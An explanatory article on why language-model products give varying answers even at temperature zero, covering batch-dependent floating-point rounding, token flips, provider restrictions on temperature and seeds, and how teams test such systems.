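# How reliable language-model systems are in production: common misconceptions, and how to test systems whose answers vary

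## What would it mean for a language-model system to be reliable?

A large language model is a program that continues a given text by predicting one small piece at a time. Companies use these models to build products such as customer service assistants, software that summarises medical conversations and tools that search legal documents. Many of these products are agents, meaning the model can also call other software, for example to look up an order or make a payment, and then continue from the result. A product is in production once real users depend on it.

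Ordinary software usually returns the same result for the same input, and engineers built their testing habits on that. A language-model system may approve a request in the morning and refuse an identical one in the afternoon, even though nobody has changed the system.

An imaginary online retailer uses an assistant to handle refunds. When a customer writes to ask for one, the assistant checks the customer's identity, looks up the order and consults the refund policy. It then approves the request, refuses it or passes it to a member of staff. If it approves, it issues the payment and writes a reply. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery, and a person must approve any payment above $100. Customer service was the most common main use of agents in the survey for LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, named by 26.5% of the 1,340 respondents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*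 (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in simulated airline customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation.

### How a model chooses the next token

Software first cuts the prompt, the text that goes into the model, into tokens. A token is the unit of text, a word or part of one, that a model reads and produces one at a time. For every token in its vocabulary the model then computes a logit, a raw score for that token as the next piece of text. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) sets it out in the standard form:

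$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $K$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of next token is. The software draws one token at random, using the probabilities as weights, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Suppose the refund assistant has written "Your refund is" and only three tokens can follow, with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

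| Next token | Logit | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approved | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 100% |
| denied | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 0% |
| pending | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

At temperature 1, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the top token's probability is 7.39 divided by 11.11, or 66.5%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every logit before the exponential, so the values become 54.60, 7.39 and 1, and the top token's probability rises to 86.7%. Temperature zero doesn't work in the formula, which divides by the temperature. At that setting, software skips the random draw and always takes the top-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

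If a thousand customers sent this same request at temperature 1, about 245 of them would read "denied". The error would also affect the rest of the answer, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. After "denied", the model goes on to give reasons for a refusal.

Temperature changes only how the software picks a token from the logits, the model's scores for each possible next token. At temperature zero, the software picks the highest-scoring token, even if it is wrong. This method, called greedy decoding, is guaranteed to give the same output each time only if the logits are the same, and on a shared server they can shift slightly depending on what other requests the machine is processing. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) and *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) both use the word "theoretically" to qualify the claim that temperature zero gives a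 fixed output.

### Where variation enters a deployed system

The model is one layer of the product. Variation can enter at each of the others too.

| Layer | In the refund assistant | How variation enters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained program that turns a prompt into logits | Random draws above temperature zero; a new model version |
| Serving software | The provider's servers, which compute a group of users' requests, a batch, together | Small differences in arithmetic from one batch to another |
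| Harness | The software around the model: prompts, tools, retries, limits and memory | An edited prompt, a changed default, an extra retry |
| Tools | The order, identity and payment services that the harness calls | Timeouts, error messages, a new response format |
| Data | Order records, the refund policy, earlier messages | A revised policy; a search that returns another passage |
| Users | The customers who write in | New wording, another language, missing details |

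A bug in the harness can discard a setting without the developer knowing. Agno's *Honor temperature=0 on Claude for deterministic output* (2026) describes a fix for one such bug in a toolkit for building agents. When a developer set the temperature to zero, the toolkit treated the zero as an empty field and dropped it, so Anthropic's Claude models ran at their default temperature, near 1.0. Developers who set no temperature run a similar risk, because defaults differ between providers and may change over time, as *LLM Code Smells* (2026) warns. It recommends that developers always state the value in their code.

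Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which uses operating data from more than a thousand of the monitoring company's customers, notes that failure rates can also shift without an obvious change in the code, when the model, prompt or retrieval (the search that fetches documents for the model) changes. The retailer therefore needs to test the whole system rather than the model alone. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise says that evaluating any agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

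### Deterministic, consistent, accurate, reliable

People use these four words almost interchangeably, but the refund assistant shows why they should not. A task is one test case with a defined way to tell success from failure. A run is one attempt by the system at one task. A grader, which may be a program, a person or another model, decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic's guide describes a similar refund task. Programs check that the customer's ticket is resolved, that the refund went through, that the agent verified the customer's identity and that the amount was no more than $100, while a model assesses whether the reply showed empathy and explained the outcome. Success ultimately depends on the payment record, because an assistant can write "your refund is on its way" without having sent the money.

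A system is deterministic if it always gives exactly the same output for the same input. It is consistent if repeated runs of the same task agree, whether they are right or wrong. It is accurate if its runs succeed, and people usually report accuracy as the share of tasks that succeeded. It is reliable if it works dependably over time and across repeated runs, reworded requests and faults, and if its failures are foreseeable and do limited harm.

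Suppose a customer asks for a refund 33 days after ordering and 25 days after delivery. The policy counts from delivery, so she is entitled to it. If the assistant counts from the order date and sends her an identical refusal every time, it is deterministic and consistent but wrong. If it approves every time in slightly different words, it is consistent and accurate without being deterministic, and the varied wording won't bother customers. If it approves in nine runs out of ten, its accuracy on this task is 90%, but the answer she gets depends on luck. An assistant can also be accurate and consistent on the test and still be unreliable. It may approve in every test run, then refuse when she writes "I want my money back" instead of "refund", or pay her twice because the payment service was slow to respond.

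Researchers disagree about whether reliability should include correctness. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses the IEEE's 1990 definition of reliability, which is the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period in a specified environment. By that definition, an assistant that always refuses valid requests has zero reliability. Rabanser and colleagues wanted measures independent of accuracy, and drew on aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing. They divide reliability into consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether the system can tell when it is likely to fail) and safety (limits on the harm a failure does). An agent that fails a task in every run gets a perfect consistency score on that task.

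Each approach misses something the retailer needs. The IEEE definition counts a clumsy reply and a payment to the wrong person as one failure each. With separate measures, a system that consistently refuses requests would look good until somebody checked its accuracy. The definition given above therefore includes both doing the job and failing in bounded ways. How reliable a system needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when it acts alone. If a member of staff approves each refund, errors waste time, but without that check they cost customers money.

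### What people who build these systems believe

Nine beliefs recur in developers' guides, in research papers and in the habits of product teams:

- Temperature zero makes a model's answers repeat.
- A developer who wants identical outputs can force them with the right settings.
- One clean test run is enough.
- A system that always gives the same output is a reliable one.
- The average success rate sums up how well a system works.
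- A version that scores a few points higher is the better version.
- A language model can stand in for a person as grader.
- A benchmark score, the result on a public set of test tasks, predicts performance on a company's own work.
- A system that has passed its tests stays as it was.

The belief that temperature zero always gives the same output is the easiest to document, because suppliers still publish it. Cohere, which develops models, tells customers that "a temperature of 0 will always yield the same output", in a guide whose sample code calls a model from May 2026. It repeats the sentence in Cohere's *Temperature*. When Agno announced its May 2026 fix, it said that zero now "produces the deterministic output you asked for". An independent site, in Claude Skills Guide's *Claude Temperature Settings (2026)*, promises the same output every time and offers three matching runs as evidence.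 Three runs are too few to show this, since an answer that came up 90% of the time would appear in all three 73% of the time. In its list of common questions, the guide's answer to whether temperature zero is truly deterministic is "Nearly".

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but other sources of randomness remain, so a fixed input can still give different outputs. The belief that it cannot is understandable because, as the blogger zansara explains, it would follow if the draw were the only source of randomness. *GYROval* (2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation, which warns that results at zero "will not be fully deterministic", and reports that the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs of one model at that setting. OpenAI's wording was vaguer. A thread on its developer forum, *Clarifications on setting temperature = 0*, quotes a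 reference page that calls low values "more focused and deterministic", and one participant, who still saw results differ at zero, asks the company for an official explanation. Rabanser and colleagues could not set a temperature on the reasoning models they tested, which work through intermediate steps before answering, because the providers don't offer that control.

Cohere's guide also supports the second belief. It says that consecutive requests with the same seed, a number that fixes the random draws, will produce the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. Mistral, another model developer, comes close to the belief that sameness is quality. Its guide lists mathematics, classification and healthcare among the fields that need high accuracy, says that for these "a deterministic model is a must", and recommends very low temperatures. For a program that sorts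 articles into classes, it recommends a temperature of zero to "always pick the best token", where "best" can only mean highest-scoring.

Common research practices reinforce the beliefs about single runs, averages and small gains. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one run per task is standard practice for evaluating coding agents in papers, model releases and public leaderboards, and that many papers claim small improvements on that basis. Rabanser and colleagues report that average task success is also the dominant measure for agents generally.

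People who build products on language models trust benchmarks and model judges, which are language models used as graders, less than the sales material suggests. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 of them. Several consult leaderboards when they choose a model, but none reported running a comprehensive benchmark suite on a product, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". Three used model judges, and another rejected them as a "black box". Twelve begin with what they call vibe checks, informal trials judged by a person's impression of the output.

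The broadest picture of practice comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. Of those responses, 86 described agents in production or in a pilot, and 68% of these agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Among the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% rely on human checking and 52% on model judges. Since 39% use both, few use a judge without human checks. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no benchmark set of their own and worked from user feedback, live comparisons and monitoring. Asked for their top development challenge, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, and 17% chose compliance. Pan and colleagues caution that their respondents probably lean towards their own professional networks and that the figures are not estimates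 for the whole industry.

LangChain sells tools for building and monitoring agents, and 63% of its respondents work in technology, so its survey is also skewed. It ran in late 2025, when 57.3% of respondents had agents in production. About a third (32%) named quality as the main barrier to putting agents into production. Just over half (52.4%) test on fixed sets of tasks before release. Among those with agents in production, 94% have some means of observing what the agents do, but only 44.8% evaluate the quality of live output. Teams may skip this evaluation because they believe a tested system stays the same, but a shortage of time and staff would explain the gap equally well. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed keep old models running because a newer one can break a working agent, so they clearly do not hold that belief.

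More recent figures suggest that agents remain common in production. In Temporal's *How engineers use AI agents today* (2026), a survey of more than 500 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Britain, 49.1% had agents in production. Testing needed improvement even at Microsoft, despite its ample resources. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft teams by Nahar and colleagues, with 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which 76.6% of the effort went into manual testing and only 36.3% of teams had proper means of evaluation.

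## Why does the same request get different answers at temperature zero?

At temperature zero, the refund assistant can give different answers to the same words only if the model's logits are different. The logits can differ because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result, and that order depends on how busy the server is.

### Rounding makes the order of addition matter

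Computers store the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines in September 2025, illustrates the resulting rounding with a format that holds three significant digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 should give 1,253.4, but the format rounds the sum to 1,250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

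How much disappears depends on the order of the additions. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives these two results:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0$$

$$0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first line, the computer adds 0.1 to a number so large that the 0.1 is lost to rounding, so subtracting the large number gives zero. In the second line, the two large numbers cancel first, and adding 0.1 gives 0.1. This happens because floating-point addition is not associative, meaning that (a+b)+c does not always equal a+(b+c) as it would on paper. Thinking Machines took eight numbers that add up to zero, added them in 10,000 random orders, and got 102 different totals, all of them tiny.

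A logit is computed through a long chain of sums, many with thousands of terms. If the software adds the terms in a different order, the logit comes out slightly different. The question is why the order would change between two identical requests.

### The popular explanation: threads that finish in random order

The usual explanation involves the graphics processors, or GPUs, that run these models. A GPU splits its work among many threads that run at the same time. The threads supposedly finish in an unpredictable order, and the GPU adds up their partial results as they arrive, so every run adds in a different order. This explanation still circulates. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes parallel threads whose results are added in an order that varies with scheduling, batch size or the choice of GPU routine. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) also lists thread scheduling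 among the reasons.

A GPU program can return different totals for the same input if it relies on atomic adds, which let many cores add to the same total. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is counted, but not the order in which contributions arrive. However, Thinking Machines points out that the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. Programmers can add in parallel without them by giving each core its own sum, or by splitting a sum of 100 numbers into five sums of 20 and combining the subtotals in a fixed order.

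Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times, and all the results were bit-for-bit identical. If random thread timing were the cause of the varying answers, some of those results should have differed. The company concludes that the forward pass repeats exactly whenever the server processes the same set of requests.

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports that the GPU routines in the forward pass do not use atomic additions. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran each test text alone twice, then in a batch. The model chose the same tokens in both solo runs in every valid experiment.

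Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reran the same prompts through the same serving software and found that 0.86% of the outputs differed. The book does not identify the cause. The software may have grouped the prompts differently between runs, which would fit the explanation that follows, but nobody checked.

### What changes is the size of the batch

A GPU works most efficiently when it is full, so a server processes many users' requests together in a batch. A customer who asks for a refund early in the morning may share a batch with three other people's requests, and at noon with thirty. The server also adds and removes requests between tokens, so the batch can change several times during a single reply. Neither the customer nor the retailer can see what is in the batch or when it changes.

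Low-level GPU routines, called kernels, add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size. Thinking Machines traces this through the three operations in the forward pass that involve long sums.

Normalisation rescales a list of numbers by their typical size, so the kernel has to add up the whole list. When the batch is large, each core adds one list from start to finish. When the batch is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each list among several cores and combines their subtotals, which changes the order in which the same numbers are added.

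Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of products. One core can compute each sum in full when the batch is large, but when the batch is small, the kernel may divide each sum between cores, a technique called split-K. The kernel may also use different hardware instructions for a small batch, which add the products in a different order.

In attention, the model weighs the earlier tokens in the text, which involves summing over them. The order of addition can also depend on how the server splits up a single request. Suppose a kernel works in blocks of 32 tokens, and the server has already processed 80 tokens and stored the results, with 48 more to process. If the kernel handles the stored and new tokens separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second, five in total. If it handles all 128 together, it needs four,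 so the numbers are grouped and rounded differently.

Thinking Machines showed the effect with one row of numbers and a matrix. It multiplied the row by the matrix on its own, then again as the first of 2,048 rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the two answers differed by as much as 1,669. That is small compared with the running totals in the test, which reach about a billion. Each calculation gives the same result every time it runs.

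Batch invariance means that a request's result does not depend on which or how many other requests share its batch. Most standard kernels lack it. Gond and colleagues checked common ones and found that the usual routines for matrix multiplication and normalisation are not batch-invariant, while one widely used attention routine is, with a particular setting. They also make clear that the size and shape of the batch affect a request's result, but the content of the other requests does not.

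The engineers who run a server can call it deterministic because it returns the same result for the same batch. Its users can still get different answers to the same request, because each customer controls only one request in the batch, and the others depend on how many people are using the server at that moment.

A larger batch does not necessarily change the logits more. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batches of 16, 32 and 64 changed them in statistically identical ways, which suggests that the kernels added numbers in the same order for all three. The effect also changed abruptly with text length. In a small model with half a billion parameters, batching changed the gap between the two highest logits at about 54% of steps when the texts were 256 tokens long. At 384 tokens, the figure was about the same for batches of 8 and 16 but zero for a batch of 32. At 512 tokens it was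 zero for every batch size, so a developer who tested only at that length would miss the problem.

### How a tiny shift becomes a different answer

Most of these shifts don't change which word the model picks. In the earlier example, "approved" had a logit of 2 and "denied" had a logit of 1, so moving either by a few hundredths leaves "approved" on top. But if the customer's case is unclear, the logits might be 1.52 for "approved" and 1.50 for "denied". A shift of 0.03 can then reverse their order, and the assistant writes "denied" and goes on to explain a refusal. Researchers call this a token flip.

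Measurements confirm that flips happen at near-ties. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared next-token choices at 32,640 steps, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 steps (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart.

In *MarginGate*, Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) tested five larger models on mathematics and programming tasks and found higher flip rates, between 0.3% and 1.3% of steps. In four of the models, the competing token was always among the top three candidates. In the fifth, a reasoning model, the competing token was outside the top 50 in about 10% of flips, so near-ties do not explain all of them.

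A long answer is at greater risk of a flip because it contains more near-ties, not because rounding errors build up along the way. Chu and colleagues looked for such a buildup by comparing the results that the model stores as it writes. The difference between the two runs stayed flat until the first flip and then jumped, by a factor of 41 in one measure for Llama-3.1-8B. By then the two runs were continuing different texts.

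Gond and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared outputs. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server handling six requests per second. In a typical case, the two outputs matched exactly for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost none of the tokens at the same positions matched.

When the same request is run twice through an agent, the first difference may be in the action it takes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives the example of a customer-support assistant whose next output might be an instruction to look up the order or to pass the case to a person. The two instructions are identical up to the name of the tool, so a single token can decide which one the software carries out.

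### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

The 80 different completions mentioned earlier come from an experiment that Thinking Machines ran to test its explanation. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and let the model write 1,000 tokens each time.

The 1,000 runs produced 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, where the model was about to give Feynman's birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 runs produced at most 8 of the 80 texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72.

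Thinking Machines then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and repeated the experiment. All 1,000 completions were identical. This is the strongest evidence for the diagnosis, because the experiment changed only the suspected cause and the variation disappeared. The new kernels run more slowly, so companies have a reason not to use them everywhere.

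The experiment used one model and one prompt, so the figure of 80 may not apply to others. A shorter or more factual question might have produced the same text every time. Thinking Machines believes that varying load is the main reason nearly all commercial services give different answers at temperature zero, but it ran this test on its own server, so the explanation is a well-supported inference for services such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

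Both birthplaces are also correct, since Queens is part of New York City. Many flips are like this and only change the wording.

### How small chances add up

Even a rare flip becomes likely in a long enough answer. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens contains at least one flip is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing between runs, a 500-token answer stays the same with probability 0.9999^500, or 0.951, so it diverges about 5% of the time. A reasoning model's 10,000-token trace of intermediate steps diverges about 63% of the time.

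The rate of one in 10,000 is only an example, and a low one. The table also shows the lowest and highest rates that Chu and colleagues measured.

| Tokens that flip | 150-token reply | 500-token answer | 10,000-token reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (illustration) | 1.5% | 4.9% | 63.2% |
| 0.3% (lowest measured) | 36.3% | 77.7% | over 99.9% |
| 1.3% (highest measured) | 86.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

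An experiment by Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty provides a check on the formula. Their model answered 256 mathematics questions, once one at a time and once in batches of 32. The answers averaged 119 tokens, and 197 tokens flipped, a rate of about 0.65%. The formula predicts that 54% of the answers will diverge, and 53.8% did. For a second version of the model, whose tokens flipped less often, the formula predicts 39%, and the measured figure was 38.1%.

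The formula works for an average over many different requests but can be misleading for any one of them. It treats every token as equally likely to flip, but in a given answer the near-ties occur at particular places. All 1,000 answers about Feynman agreed for 102 tokens and then split at the same word. A refund request whose answer has no near-ties could get the same answer every time, while a borderline one could get different answers from day to day.

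The measured rates may also overstate how often two identical requests get different answers in ordinary use, because the experiments compare batched results with either a request run alone or a fixed reference calculation. On a busy server, both requests might land in large batches for which the kernels add numbers in the same order, and their answers would then match.

### Which tokens are most exposed

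In work published in January 2026, Fu and colleagues examined the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. They tested four open models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They took questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions on 57 subjects, and ran each one in batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other questions chosen at random. They ran every configuration 50 times and compared the runs only up to the first point where the texts diverged, so that the probabilities being compared always followed the same text.

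Most probabilities barely moved. Among the ten likeliest tokens at each step, about 90% varied by less than 0.01% across the 50 runs, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The variation was largest for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Near 0 and near 1 it was negligible. (The paper's abstract gives the range as 0.1 to 0.9.)

The logits moved by similar amounts at every level of probability. The difference comes from softmax, which turns logits into probabilities. With only two candidate tokens, their probabilities depend only on the gap between their logits. If the gap is zero, each token has a probability of 50%, and widening the gap by 0.1 raises the leader to 52.5%. If the leader is already at 99%, the same change adds less than a tenth of a percentage point.

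At temperature zero, where decoding is greedy, a small shift in probabilities changes the chosen token only when the top two candidates are almost level. A token at 80% would still be chosen, even though its probability moves measurably. Above temperature zero, these shifts matter more directly because they change the odds of each random draw, but the retailer would have trouble noticing them because the draw itself adds far more variation.

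The results were similar across all four models, all four processors, and versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues conclude that some models vary more than others because they are uncertain more often or write longer answers. They suggest that a developer could estimate how easily an answer might change from a single run, by counting the tokens that had a nearly as likely alternative. For the refund assistant, that would mean checking whether another token was nearly as likely as "approved".

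Fu and colleagues also found that larger batches produced larger variations, whereas Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size hardly mattered. Neither study settles the question, but their set-ups may explain the disagreement. Fu and colleagues filled their batches with random questions, which vary in length, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty used texts of a fixed length.

### Other causes

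Batch size is the best-established cause of variation at temperature zero. Several other causes can add to the variation, but the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

**Numerical precision** has strong support as a contributing cause. Servers usually store numbers in 16 bits to save memory and time, commonly in the bf16 or fp16 format. Of the two, bf16 keeps fewer significant digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran the same 32,640 steps in both formats and in the more precise 32-bit format, fp32. They counted 320 flips in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. The smallest possible shift in a logit was exactly 8 times larger in bf16 than in fp16, and 8,192 times larger in fp16 than in fp32, as expected from the number of digits in each format. Precision determines how far the logits move when the order of addition changes, but it does not make answers vary by itself.

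**Hardware and software versions** also cause differences, though nobody has measured how often they affect commercial services. According to *IsoMoE* (2026), the number and type of GPUs can change the output of greedy decoding, partly because different hardware rounds intermediate results differently. Thinking Machines warns that its matrix test may return a different value on another GPU or software version. A provider that runs several generations of GPU could give two answers to the same request, depending on which machine received it. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that Apple's graphics software gave identical results for batched and unbatched text in conditions where Nvidia's did not. They conclude that, for this type of operation, the differences come from how programmers write the kernels and are not an inevitable result of floating-point arithmetic.

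**The serving software's settings** can change the text of many answers. Verma ran three models on 256 school mathematics problems each, using two attention kernels that implement the same mathematics. Switching kernels changed the text of between 39% and 55% of the answers, though a different text can still reach the same result. Turning on prefix caching, which stores the results for an opening passage that many requests share, changed between 30% and 52%.

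Every conversation with the refund assistant probably begins with the same instructions and refund policy. The server reuses the results of processing that text if they are still cached from an earlier customer's request, and computes them again if the cache has been cleared. The example of 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones shows one way this could change the rounding, but Verma did not isolate the cause.

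**Mixture-of-experts routing** is the most debated explanation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a component called a router sends each token to a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. Many large models work this way, including the Qwen3-235B model in the Feynman experiment. Routing could cause variation in two ways.

One possible cause is competition for space in mixture-of-experts models. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (Puigcerver, Riquelme and colleagues, 2023) points out that some designs limit how many tokens each expert can accept. If a batch mixes several users' texts, their tokens compete for the available places, and one user's token may go to a different expert because another user's token took its place. The content of other people's requests would then matter as well as their number. This mechanism is sound in principle, but it depends on the server enforcing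 such limits. It evidently played no part in the Feynman experiment, where batch-invariant arithmetic alone made all 1,000 answers identical.

The other mechanism is that routers can amplify rounding errors. A router picks the experts with the highest scores, so a rounding error can flip a near-tie between two experts, just as it can between two tokens. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared routing for the same texts in two programs, one for serving a model and one for training it. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. These figures compare two separate programs, so they don't measure how often routing changes between two runs on the same server.

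The only direct comparison of batch effects comes from Verma, who sent one prompt through several batch sizes and repeated the whole sweep five times. Two ordinary models gave one and two distinct answers, while two mixture-of-experts models gave two and an average of 3.8. An earlier single sweep showed a sharper contrast, two answers against four, but that contrast disappeared when he repeated the test. The models also differ in size and design, and Verma did not record which experts the routers chose. So mixture-of-experts models may well be more sensitive to batch size, but the evidence does not yet show that routing is the reason.

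## Can a developer force outputs to repeat?

Developers can make a model's outputs repeat exactly if they run it on their own servers and accept slower answers. They cannot do this through a commercial service, and the largest providers have been withdrawing the settings that came closest. An output repeats only if the random draw that picks each token and the logits that set the odds for that draw both stay fixed. Temperature and seeds affect only the draw. Customers normally cannot hold the logits fixed through their requests, because the logits shift with the number of requests the server processes together.

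### Temperature

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none". Reasoning effort controls how much intermediate work the model does before it answers. The same rule applies to top_p, which limits the choice to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. In the earlier example, "approved" had a probability of 66.5%, so a top_p of 0.5 would leave it as the only candidate, which has the same effect as setting temperature to zero.

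GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer the "none" reasoning setting, so their users cannot set a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none". The retailer could therefore run its refund assistant on Luna at temperature zero, but the assistant would lose the reasoning steps that might help with an awkward case, such as the customer who wrote 33 days after ordering and 25 days after delivery.

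Developers also can't get the probabilities of the most likely tokens when reasoning is on. Fu and colleagues suggested using those probabilities to identify fragile answers, by counting the tokens that had a nearly as likely alternative. The retailer can't use this method with a GPT-6 model that reasons.

Anthropic went further, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Claude Opus 4.7, launched in April 2026, returns an error if a request sets temperature, top_p or top_k (which limits the draw to a fixed number of the most likely tokens) to anything but the default. Anthropic applied the same rule to Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June. In October it released a new version of its API, the interface through which programs send requests. Under that version, a request that includes any of the three settings fails on every model, even at its default value, according to Anthropic's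 *API versions*.

| Model or interface | Can a developer set the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning effort "none" |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 | No, any value except the default returns an error |
| Every Claude model, under the October 2026 API version | No, any value returns an error |

For now, a developer can still avoid the rule by using an older model with the 2023 API version, since Anthropic promises to keep existing inputs working within each version. Sonnet 4.6 seems to qualify, because a November 2026 release note describes how a non-default temperature affects the watermark in that model's text. But Anthropic's newest programming toolkits use the October version by default, and Anthropic eventually retires older models.

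OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three settings for Opus 4.7, so a request with temperature zero succeeds and no error alerts the developer that the zero has no effect. LiteLLM, which makes similar gateway software, warns that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects a non-default temperature or top_p. Following the advice in *LLM Code Smells* to always state the temperature in the code now makes some requests fail.

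Without a temperature setting, answers vary far more than they would from rounding alone. If the model gave its top token a probability of 99.9% at every step, which is higher than most text allows, two runs of 1,000 tokens would still match only about 13.5% of the time.

### Seeds and fingerprints

A seed fixes the random numbers used in the draw. One way to make the draw is to lay the candidate tokens along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability, and pick the token where the random number falls. In the refund example at temperature 1, "approved" runs from 0 to 0.665, "denied" from there to 0.910, and "pending" takes the rest. If the seed produces 0.700 at this step, the assistant writes "denied" every time, even though "approved" is more probable.

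A fixed seed also guarantees the same choice only if the boundaries between the options stay in the same place. If the seed produces 0.664 and a rounding difference moves the first boundary from 0.665 to 0.663, "approved" becomes "denied". At temperature zero the software makes no random draw, so a seed has no effect.

OpenAI introduced a seed parameter for two models in November 2023. In *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), the company promised "(mostly) consistent outputs". It also began to return each answer with a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the combination of model, infrastructure and configuration that produced the answer. OpenAI expected the fingerprint to change a few times a year when it updated its systems. It said outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched.

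In OpenAI's own demonstration, fixing the seed did not make every output repeat. OpenAI first asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with no seed and a temperature of 0.7, and got five different texts. It then made the same request five times with a seed of 123 and a temperature of zero. All five answers had the same fingerprint, but only two were identical. Two others differed from those only in how the last sentence ended, and the fifth had a different layout and extra details. OpenAI's measure of the average distance in meaning between the first answer and the others fell from 0.114 to 0.045. OpenAI changed the temperature and the seed together, and a seed has no effect at temperature zero, so the demonstration shows only the effect of lowering the temperature.

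Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Its *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* gives an example in which GPT-4o tells a story about the beginning of the universe three times, with a seed of 42, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 50 tokens. Two of the stories match, and the other diverges in its third sentence. Microsoft warns that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and the fingerprint are the same. It also says that longer outputs generally repeat less reliably, as the formula in the previous section predicts.

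Cohere recommends its seed parameter for debugging and testing. In its example, two requests for a random word both return "onomatopoeia". Rounding has few chances to change an answer that short, so the example is a poor guide to whether a refund decision of several hundred tokens would repeat.

OpenAI has since deprecated both features, meaning it discourages their use and may remove them. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* still describes the seed as a "best effort" and says "Determinism is not guaranteed". OpenAI recommends its newer Responses interface for new projects, but a developer in a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, could not find a seed parameter in that interface. Another participant called the seed a "false promise" and suggested setting top_p to one in a million instead. That would leave only the most likely token at each step, which amounts to greedy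 decoding and is just as exposed to shifting logits. The top_p setting is also unavailable on the GPT-6 models while they reason.

### Running the model on one's own servers

A company that self-hosts an open model also controls the logits. It can keep the model, software and type of GPU the same, and it can choose how the server does the arithmetic.

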